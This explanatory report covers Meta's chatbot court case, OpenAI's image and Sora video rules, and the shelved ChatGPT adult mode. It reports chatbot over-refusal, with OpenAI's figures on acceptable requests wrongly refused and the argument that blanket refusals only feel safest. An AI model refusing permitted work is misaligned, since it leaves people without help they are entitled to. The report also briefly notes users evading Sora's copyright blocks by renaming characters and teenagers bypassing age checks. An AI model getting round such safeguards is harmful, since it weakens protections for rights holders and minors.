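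Meta was developing a new version of the characters for adults and teenagers, and a spokesperson, Sophie Vogel, said the company did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. This explains the delay in the controls but not really the suspension, since Meta had let teenagers use the characters without such controls for about two years and could have continued for a few more months.

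The trial is a more obvious reason. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta disclosed the change quietly on a Friday, days before the trial began, in an update to its October blog post. The internal messages became public the following Monday. Meta knew what they contained and may have preferred to face a jury without romantic characters for teenagers on its platforms. Both explanations can be true, since a company already rebuilding a product would lose less by withdrawing the old one.

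### The New Mexico judgment

The trial was mainly about Facebook and Instagram as social networks, but chatbots came up. On February 16, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist testifying for the state, said internal documents showed that Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). That day Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If Meta held the product back because of those tests, its testing worked in at least that case.

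On March 24 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the risks of its platforms. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this was less than a fifth of what the state had sought. The verdict was about what Meta told the public, so it did not settle who had approved the chatbot rules or whether Zuckerberg had overruled anyone.

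The second phase, in May, had no jury. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address it (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million.

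Meta had spent much of the trial presenting evidence that teenagers work hard to get around its age checks and safety tools. In brief and rather irritated remarks, Biedscheid wrote that the company nonetheless expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found it foreseeable that teenagers and others would use the bots mischievously or maliciously. His reasoning is also a reply to the complaint that the *Journal*'s tests were contrived, since a company that expects teenagers to test its limits should expect them to try what a reporter tries.

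He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults there from simulating or discussing such interactions with a minor. The first requirement covers romantic interactions short of explicit sex, which the leaked standards had allowed. The second resembles what Sinha and Davis had wanted 31 months earlier, but Meta would now answer to a court if it failed to comply.

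The order covers only New Mexico, and Biedscheid exempted WhatsApp from his orders because the app does not recommend people or content to teenagers. That reason is sensible when the danger is an adult predator finding a child, but it has little to do with chatbots. Meta's chatbots have been available on WhatsApp, so a teenager in New Mexico might still have a romantic conversation with one there without Meta breaching the order.

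It also depends on knowing who is under 18. Judge Biedscheid declined to require the stricter age checks that the state wanted, partly because federal privacy law limits the data companies may collect from young children. He also made the displacement argument, predicting that high barriers at Meta alone would send users to other platforms. But if Meta believes a user is a minor and cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise.

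Meta said it would appeal, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, Reuters, 2026). It said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would defend itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts." The measures last five years, but that period is paused during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures.

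### What teenagers can use now

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have brought its AI characters back for teenagers. In January it told TechCrunch that the new characters would stick to subjects such as sports and education, which would make them much more restricted than the companions Zuckerberg reportedly wanted.

Teenagers can still talk to Meta AI. In October 2026, Meta added parental supervision to the assistant's separate app. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the tools are global and also let parents restrict what their teenagers do in the app. There is a decent case for hiding the conversations, since a teenager may ask a chatbot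 about something that would be dangerous to reveal at home. But a parent who sees only the topics will have trouble telling whether a teenager has asked the chatbot about relationships or has formed one with it.

All of this works only for teenagers whom Meta recognises as teenagers. In November, Meta expanded its use of AI age detection on Instagram, Facebook and Threads (Holt, 2026, *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*). A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult can still open the adult characters.

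## OpenAI relaxes its rules for images and video

Meta's chatbot rules became public through a leak, whereas OpenAI announced its changes itself. It relaxed its image rules in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT an image generator built into its GPT-4o model, and its head of model behaviour published the reasons that week. Six months later the company launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. OpenAI changed several of Sora's rules within weeks and closed the app less than seven months after launch.

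### Public figures, swastikas and body shapes

OpenAI designed its earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, to block images of any public figure. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It could also show hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the picture did not clearly endorse extremists. Erotic images, sexual deepfakes and extremist propaganda remained banned, and users could not edit photographs of children. OpenAI also blocked requests for the style of a living artist, but users still made a flood of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025).

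Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, explained the policy in a personal essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. ChatGPT used to refuse to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive. Jang argued that broad bans feel safest to the people who write them because nobody counts the jokes and lessons that a refusal prevents. Her colleagues would ask whether better memes were worth having if people could use them to hurt others. Jang thought it unfair that small everyday pleasures had to be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

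The argument is good, but her example also shows its limits. A man who wants to see himself heavier and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate can type the same request. OpenAI conceded in the addendum that users might bully people in ways only the victim would recognise, and asked people to report abuse.

Jang defended the opt-out for public figures as fairer because she did not want employees to decide who was "important enough" to protect. But the people depicted have to learn that the opt-out exists and then request it themselves. It also does little for a private person whose photo someone else uploads.

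One of OpenAI's most senior people in model behaviour argued for looser limits, whereas safety staff at xAI and Meta had mostly argued for tighter ones. In her essay, published in launch week, she mentioned "thoughtful debates" and expected some readers to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its standards, but the essay can't show whether her colleagues agreed with her. The addendum's credits include Ryan Beiermeister, who later opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. She was evidently willing to work on a product with looser rules, though the credit doesn't prove that she supported the image policy.

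Jang did not mention competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that xAI and others already restricted images less, which may have put pressure on OpenAI.

### What a refusal costs

OpenAI published some evidence for Jang's view. It had outside testers try to defeat the guardrails, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It ran the test with only the filters that block prompts and finished images, and again with the chat model also able to refuse. These are the error rates, worked out from the scores in the addendum:

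| Type of request | Guardrails | Output that broke the rules | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| All topics | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | Filters only | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | Filters and chat refusals | 4.8% | 20.5% |

Across all topics, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the number of wrongful refusals. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how harmful the violations are, since a sexual deepfake does far more damage than a wrongly refused request for a birthday card. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the refusals changed the rates of violations and wrongful refusals by only 0.3 percentage points each.

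These tests also can't show whether the new policy was wise, because OpenAI graded the pictures against that policy. If a company starts to permit swastikas in history lessons, such pictures no longer count as failures, and the safety score can improve without any change in what the system draws.

OpenAI was much more cautious about children than xAI would be with Grok. Its classifier for uploaded photographs recognised 97% of the realistic images of children in a test set. About a fifth of the images it labelled as children did not show children, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to give doubtful images that label.

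The launch triggered no additional tests under OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, which left the decision to the company's ordinary policy process.

### Sora's rules for the living, the dead and the fictional

OpenAI released the Sora 2 video model and the Sora app on September 30, 2025. The app was invite-only and had a feed much like TikTok's. Its cameo feature let users record their own face and voice, choose who could put them in videos, and withdraw permission later.

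Sora had stricter rules on depicting living people than ChatGPT's image generator did. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked depictions of real people, including public figures, unless they had consented through a cameo. OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it had tightened its policies because video was more realistic and added motion and sound.

The system card does not mention that this protection excludes dead people, but users soon found that Sora would depict them. The Week's *Sora 2 and the fear of an AI video future* describes deepfakes of the actor Robin Williams and scenes of the physicist Stephen Hawking being brutalised.

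OpenAI let Sora depict copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this plan before the launch, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*. People familiar with the plan told the *Journal* that OpenAI would not accept a blanket opt-out covering all of a studio's or artist's work, and had instead sent some talent agencies a link for reporting violations. Mowshowitz found that Sora already blocked characters owned by Disney and most other big studios, but protected smaller owners inconsistently. Apparently the owners best able to sue got protection without a change to the general rule.

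OpenAI tested Sora before release too. The system card reports that more than 95% of unsafe output was blocked in each of five categories: nudity, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. Outside testers also probed the use of people's likenesses, but OpenAI published no figure for how often Sora depicted people who had not consented or characters whose owners had objected. Most of Sora's first public problems involved these two kinds of depiction.

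### Two researchers and Altman's reply

Some OpenAI researchers voiced doubts on X when the app came out. John Hallman wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" and that the launch had made him uneasy, though he thought the team had worked hard to design it responsibly. Boaz Barak, also a Harvard professor, was excited but warned that it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of Facebook and TikTok, according to KnowTechie.

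These criticisms were mild, and Sam Altman had expressed similar ones himself. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, he admitted to "some trepidation" about addiction and bullying. He promised that OpenAI would make significant changes if most users did not feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better, and would discontinue the service if those changes failed.

Altman's most widely quoted answer was to a critic outside the company who had contrasted his talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos." Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* reproduces the reply, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital for AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort was still going towards artificial general intelligence. He added that it was also nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money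 given all that compute need." The reply explains why OpenAI wanted a popular product, but it does not address Hallman's worry about feeds.

Former employees disagreed as well. NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) quotes two of them anonymously. One feared that companies would "bend the rules to stay competitive." The other, an engineer, called the launch the right business decision even if it contributed to the collapse of a shared sense of reality, because "someone else would have" released such an app. This displacement argument had more support here than in Google's case, since Meta had just introduced Vibes, its own feed of AI videos. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's version included dead celebrities.

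### Who got the rules changed

OpenAI responded fastest to copyright owners. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, "not rightsholders'." Three days after the launch, Altman, in *Sora update #1*, promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness," and a share of the revenue. He warned that some characters would still get through. Some users complained that the new blocks made Sora practically useless, while others got around them by changing characters' names, according to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming*.

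Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspected that OpenAI had planned the outcry for publicity. Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, told Bloomberg Law that it was "absolutely not a press stunt" and that the company had consulted rights holders before and after the release. If it did consult them beforehand, OpenAI could have learned that many would object. Chang also said that product teams listen to his lawyers, who "put our foot down when we need to." It isn't clear from the interview whether the lawyers accepted the opt-out rule as a tolerable risk or failed to stop it.

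Dead people got a weaker version of the same protection. In October 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. jointly announced that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones. Representatives of other dead public figures could also ask for an exclusion. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, points out that OpenAI otherwise continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities. This left them unprotected if their families did not know about the videos or had nobody to represent them.

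The actors' complaint was different because OpenAI's rule already required their consent. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, objected after his voice and likeness appeared in Sora videos without his consent. That October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies, in which it expressed regret for the unintended videos and said it had strengthened its guardrails. The actors won better enforcement of the written consent policy, which stayed the same.

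The consumer group Public Citizen did not have this kind of success. In November it demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora. Fortune (2025) reported that the group's technology advocate, J.B. Branch, cited the threat to democracy and said that women were being harassed with fetish videos that got past the filters. OpenAI kept the app running. Public Citizen had no characters to license or likeness to withhold, and withdrawing the whole product would have cost OpenAI much more than blocking videos of King.

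OpenAI also loosened the restriction it had placed at Sora's launch on uploading photographs that show realistic people. Its later rules, set out in *Creating with Sora safely*, let users make videos from such photographs, subject to stricter moderation and a permanent watermark.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, and the product became unavailable on April 26. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) said the reasons were focus and growing demand for computing power. The research team would continue simulating the physical world to help develop robots.

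Sora was expensive to run. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year, and an executive who called the economics "completely unsustainable." Within days of the launch, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would have to "somehow make money" from them. He had defended Sora partly as a way to help pay for computing power, but it used far more computing power than its revenue could cover.

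OpenAI also had strategic reasons to close Sora. It was putting capital, chips and business products ahead of experiments as competition from Anthropic and Google grew, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Industry sources told The Verge that Sora had also fallen behind rival video models (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). OpenAI decided to close Sora even though Disney had agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse for use on it and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the partnership would end too.

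None of OpenAI's stated reasons for shutting down Sora concerned safety. In July 2026 Altman said that he had become addicted to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) claims in its headline that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason," but its summary gives the reason as computing power. Safety may have contributed indirectly, because stricter blocks made the app less fun for some users and moderation costs money, but nobody has shown that either affected the decision.

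Altman's pledge to close Sora if it did not improve people's lives doesn't explain the closure either. Under the pledge, users would judge this by looking back over six months, but OpenAI announced the closure six days before the app had been out that long.

### What the researchers' doubts changed

None of the documented reversals can be traced to Hallman or Barak. They worried about what an AI-generated feed would do to its users, while the October changes dealt with who could appear in the videos. OpenAI kept the feed until it closed the app. Both men also spoke after the release, when a persuasive objection could only have led OpenAI to change or withdraw the app.

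Employees may have had more influence before the launch. By default, Sora limited how long teenagers could scroll without a break, and parents could switch off the personalised feed. Altman also promised regular checks on users' mood and wellbeing. Hallman's praise for the team suggests that people with concerns like his had helped shape the design, though OpenAI has not disclosed who asked for these features or which proposals it rejected. Mowshowitz, who tried the app on the web, was unimpressed by the controls for adults. Users could type what they were in the mood for, but the request seemed to apply only to that session, and the feature appeared to be limited to iPhones.

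## OpenAI plans and shelves an adult mode for ChatGPT

In the week that OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it also shelved a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Hallman and Barak had voiced their doubts about Sora after its release, but opponents of adult mode had more than five months to argue before any release, because Sam Altman announced the feature long before it worked. Most of what outsiders know about the argument comes from two newspaper reports in March 2026, one in *The Wall Street Journal* and one in the *Financial Times*. Both relied on unnamed sources, and the *Journal* also saw internal documents.

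### From a ban to a launch date

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, barred responses containing "NSFW (not safe for work) content" (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024), but OpenAI noted in it that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. After OpenAI relaxed the rule in February 2025, users of its community forum disagreed about whether ChatGPT would now produce NSFW content, in a thread called *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* In the February edition, OpenAI described a possible "grown-up mode" that covered gore as well as erotica, and promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI had been considering the idea publicly for seventeen months when Altman announced a date for it.

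In August 2025 Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram he was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He said some short-term choices would "really juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with the company's long-term goal, and added that "sometimes we do get tempted."

On October 14 Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report, he had not told his staff beforehand. OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on users' well-being hours earlier, which added to the frustration inside the company. The next day Altman wrote that he had meant erotica as one example of giving adults more freedom, and that it had drawn far more attention than he expected. He compared the policy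 to the rules for R-rated films.

His two positions are just about compatible, since a chatbot that writes an explicit story on request is different from an animated girlfriend. But according to the *Journal*, he also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, and in August he had been proud of resisting that temptation. Because he announced the plan without warning, anyone working on it who had doubts after October 14 would be asking the chief executive to break a public promise, rather than asking the company to quietly drop an internal proposal.

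OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It planned to start with text, without erotic images, voice or video, and a spokesperson told the *Journal* that the result would be closer to "smut" than to pornography. In early March the company postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, but it still said adult mode was coming. By March 26 it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The project's internal name was "Citron mode," according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), which is based on *Financial Times* reporting.

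### The council's unanimous warning

On October 14, OpenAI introduced the advisers on its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Most are academics who study how technology affects mental health and children's development. The council had eight members at launch (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*).

The council's members had limited power from the start. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." As an example, it mentions that individual members had helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. Those decisions concerned how to build a feature, and the announcement did not promise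 the council any say in whether to release one.

In January 2026 company officials briefed the council on adult mode. The members unanimously opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI told them it intended to go ahead anyway. It isn't clear whether the members held a formal vote, but under the council's terms a vote would have made no difference.

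OpenAI had picked these advisers itself, so it could hardly dismiss them as hostile outsiders. But specialists in mental health and child development tend to notice harms to mental health and children, and nobody on the panel had the job of representing the adults who had been asking for an adult mode for two years. Agreement among eight people with similar training is less persuasive than agreement among eight with different backgrounds. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have answered them with other experts who thought the plan was safe.

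Even purely advisory opposition has some practical effect once it is on record. If adult mode had launched and a user had later died, the family's lawyers could have asked why OpenAI ignored a unanimous warning from its own experts.

### What the objectors feared

The council worried most about users becoming attached to the chatbot. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach," a phrase that made headlines. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a lover may confide in it during a crisis instead of calling a friend. If the chatbot keeps playing the devoted partner, it may go along with despair that a friend would have challenged.

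OpenAI's answer was to train its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds and encourage real-world relationships, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. It also brought in mental health specialists and set up a team on young people's well-being. These measures could help, but in the same week as the erotica plan, Altman had announced that ChatGPT would act more like a friend for users who wanted that. It would be strange for a warm, sexually available chatbot to keep suggesting that users seek relationships with other people, and those who came for companionship might well switch it off or persuade it to stop.

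Erotica might also add little to the existing problem of users becoming attached to chatbots. Vantage Point, a counselling firm, surveyed 1,012 American adults in September 2025, and nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That share seems very high, and it depends heavily on what people count as a relationship. But if even a tenth as many have one, the ban on erotica was not preventing attachment.

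In documents the *Journal* reviewed, employees raised related concerns that some people would use the chatbot compulsively, that users would drift towards more extreme material, and that virtual partners would replace real ones. These problems develop over months, so a company can't easily test for them before a launch. A tester who spends two weeks trying to make ChatGPT write something forbidden will find holes in the filter but won't learn whether a lonely person stops going out. OpenAI could have learned more from a small, longer trial with adult volunteers than from another round of such tests.

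The engineers had a different problem, which was how to allow some sexual content but not all of it. A model that declines every explicit scene only needs to recognise sex, but in adult mode it would also need to recognise who is involved and whether they consent. In the story about two people on a train, suppose the user mentions after twenty messages that the passengers are students on their way home. They could be 21 or 15. The model can ask their age, but the user can answer 21 and keep adding details that suggest they are younger, such as a school bag.

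According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI struggled to get models trained to avoid sex to write about it reliably. When it used training data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Business Today (2026) says the difficulty was in removing such material from the datasets. Both problems are likely, since a model learns from what the filter misses. The *Journal* reported similar trouble blocking scenes of child sexual abuse and non-consensual sex.

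Consent is also difficult to handle because novels about rape and its aftermath are a serious part of literature, and a filter strict enough to stop every rape scene would also block survivors writing about their own experience. An adult mode is still possible, but these problems make it a much bigger project than removing a block, which is how it may have looked in October.

### How many teenagers would get through

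According to the *Journal*, OpenAI's age prediction classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases at one stage of testing, and the company estimated internally that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

The number who would have read erotica could be lower. Some teenagers give their real age when they sign up, and OpenAI restricts their accounts without needing a prediction. If 40 million (an invented number) of the 100 million had done this and the 12% applied only to the rest, the total would fall from 12 million to 7.2 million. Altman had also promised erotica to "verified" adults, and Business Today expected that users would have to prove their age. In that case, a teenager wrongly predicted to be an adult would still have been stopped by the second check. Many fifteen-year-olds use ChatGPT for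 homework and would never look for the setting.

There is also reason to expect worse results, because teenagers have little to gain from looking older to the system until adult mode exists. Once it does, some will claim to be 25 or borrow an older brother's account. The day after the announcement, the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough," and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT.

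If OpenAI demands stronger evidence before treating a user as an adult, it lets through fewer minors but wrongly restricts more adults. The table shows how this might work, using two reported figures, the 12% and the 100 million. The other rates and the total of 700 million adult users are made up.

| Evidence required | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12% (12 million) | 3% (21 million) |
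| Stronger | 5% (5 million) | 8% (56 million) |
| Very strong | 1% (1 million) | 23% (161 million) |

Moving from the first row to the second keeps out 7 million more minors and restricts 35 million more adults, or five adults for each minor. The next step keeps out another 4 million minors and restricts another 105 million adults, about 26 for each minor. The ratio rises because the minors who are easiest to identify are caught first, and later steps increasingly catch adults whose habits resemble a teenager's.

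A restricted adult can regain full access by taking a selfie, which is a fairly small inconvenience for those willing to do it. Some will not want to give an identity service a face scan in order to read erotica. Whether OpenAI should accept this burden on adults depends on how bad it is for a minor to see the material. A better algorithm would improve every row of the table, but OpenAI would still have to make that judgment.

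The same row can also sound alarming or reassuring, depending on which figure is quoted. In the first row, 12 million minors are classed as adults, yet more than 98% of the accounts classed as adult belong to adults. An accuracy figure for age prediction is ambiguous unless the person quoting it specifies which of these they mean.

The *Financial Times* reported an error rate of more than 10%, according to Business Today's summary. The Next Web gives the rate as about 10% and takes it to mean that roughly one in ten users could be misclassified. If that covers users of all ages, it does not conflict with the *Journal*'s 12%. A 10% error rate among 800 million users means 80 million mistakes, of which 12 million could be minors treated as adults and 68 million adults treated as minors. But the *Financial Times* may have been describing the same test as the *Journal* in rounder numbers, or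 a later version that had improved a little.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. The second claim is true, but matching other companies' systems doesn't show that the error rate was low enough for this product.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in the same month as the council's meeting. She had argued that the erotica feature would harm users' well-being and child safety, according to *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (Drecksler, 2026), a short newsletter item based on press reports. These were also the council's two main concerns.

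TechSpot reported that she had been on leave before she was dismissed. OpenAI credited her with valuable contributions and denied that her dismissal was linked to her views on adult mode. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

Futurism pointed to a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started at OpenAI in early 2025, and hinted that the accusation against her was connected to it. People familiar with the programme told the *Journal* that it brought women from different parts of the company together in small groups to discuss their careers. No published account describes what she allegedly did. If the accusation concerned this programme, it would seem rather weak, but it could have concerned something else.

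OpenAI later shelved the feature, reportedly partly because of worries like hers. This makes her look right about the product, but it doesn't settle why she lost her job, because someone can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague. Nor does it clear the company, which still meant to launch the feature when it dismissed her in January.

Whatever the reason, colleagues who knew only the order of events could have concluded that opposing adult mode was dangerous. Some employees were still questioning the plan in March, however. A former senior employee told the *Financial Times* that the issue had contributed to their departure, and said that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family."

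### Why OpenAI stopped

Press accounts list at least six causes of the pause: staff, advisers, investors, technical failure, lawsuits and a change of strategy. The timing helps distinguish between them.

Objections from the council and staff were not enough on their own to stop adult mode. All the council's members objected in January, and OpenAI carried on. Some employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission of making AI that benefits humanity, and documents seen by the *Journal* show that others had flagged specific risks, but the project continued for months.

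Technical problems probably explain a good part of the delays, but they explain the indefinite hold less convincingly. A company that badly wants a product but can't yet make it safe usually announces a later date, as OpenAI had already done once.

In early March, adult mode was late but still coming, and by the 26th it had no timeline. The models are unlikely to have got worse in three weeks, and the advisers had given their opinion long before. But OpenAI's wider plans had changed. It was dropping what executives called "side quests," including Sora, to concentrate on coding assistants and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. According to Business Today, it was also preparing for a possible public offering as early as the fourth quarter.

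Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside," two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*. They had just seen that risk in January, in xAI's scandal over sexual images. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That could well be right, but nobody has reported which investors complained, how much money they had in the company, or whether they threatened to act.

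Their argument was partly about OpenAI's size. The company was worth $730 billion by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Revenue that would transform a small companion app would make little difference to a company that large, while a scandal could put off the business customers its valuation depended on. Altman seems to have hoped for more revenue from erotica. Before the pause, TechSpot noted that the adult industry is worth almost $200 billion, but a text-only mode could have competed for only a small part of that.

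Lawsuits made the risks more concrete. By March, OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. OpenAI has argued in court that any link to his death came from misuse or unforeseeable use of the product. That week, in a financial document disclosed to investors, OpenAI named the suits among the top risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also examining how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies might harm children and teenagers.

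The publicity may also have mattered. Between the delay and the pause, the *Journal* reported the "sexy suicide coach" warning. The council's objection had not stopped the project while it was private, but now investors and plaintiffs' lawyers could read it.

OpenAI says it shelved the adult mode to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. At least on paper, the company is taking the council's concern seriously. It gave no end date for the research, so the delay could reflect a real scientific question or be a polite way to cancel the feature.

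On this evidence, technical problems most likely delayed adult mode until OpenAI's priorities changed, and by then investors, lawsuits and staff had all given the company reasons to stop. The objectors got the result they wanted, but partly through luck. If the engineers had met the original December date, ChatGPT would have been writing erotica before the council objected at the January meeting.

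### Since the pause

OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan. The Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, September 2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica remained in place.

OpenAI has put more visible effort into a version for teenagers than into adult mode. On August 18 it began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version that it tries to enrol all young users in automatically, according to *ChatGPT's Stricter Teen Mode Starts Rolling Out Today* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI tightened the limits on explicit sexual content, violence, self-harm and eating disorders for users it identifies as 13 to 17. The teen version also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026).

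Elgan argues that the product is an admission by OpenAI that its adult chatbot is harmful and that the company could remove the harm if it wanted. This is unfair for most of the restrictions, since a limit that suits a thirteen-year-old can be a nuisance to an adult. The argument is stronger when the chatbot professes to care, because that can hurt adults too, and the council had worried about emotional dependence in users generally.

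Common Sense Media, which had earlier tested Grok with teenage accounts, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October. Its testers found that the chatbot behaved much like the previous version in three respects: warning parents about a child in trouble, not acting as the child's friend, and not simply doing the homework (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI describes the product as having stronger built-in protections and a focus on learning. None of the three complaints is about erotica, but they matter for the age gate because correctly identifying a teenager does little good if the version the teenager then gets is not much safer.

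The legal risk has grown since March, which would make it harder for an executive to justify bringing adult mode back. On October 14, 2026, a year to the day after Altman's announcement, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta, and five private complaints arrived around the same time.

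The October 2026 Model Spec does not seem to have relaxed the rule on erotica. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on context, oversight and human agency, changes to some default behaviours, and the removal of much of the advice on style. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar to the old in practice. The red lines did not change, but that is not evidence either way, because the ban on erotica was always a System rule, not a red line.

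## The arguments for looser limits and the evidence of harm

OpenAI says it shelved adult mode to wait for long-term research on sexual chat and emotional attachment. Some research already existed, including a large trial that OpenAI staff had helped run a year earlier. But the case for looser limits depends only partly on such results, because it is also about who should decide what an adult may read.

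### Freedom for adults

Adults in most countries can buy or write an erotic novel without explaining why. Sam Altman presented ChatGPT's planned erotica as a way to "treat adult users like adults," according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). One chatbot's refusal does little damage to anyone's freedom when there are other ways to write a sex scene. But if millions of people draft their stories with a handful of chatbots, the tastes of a few policy teams start to matter, and novelists face limits that word processors don't impose.

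Satire provides a similar argument for looser limits. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians without their permission, and a rule that blocks every picture of a public figure blocks satirical cartoons as well as forgeries.

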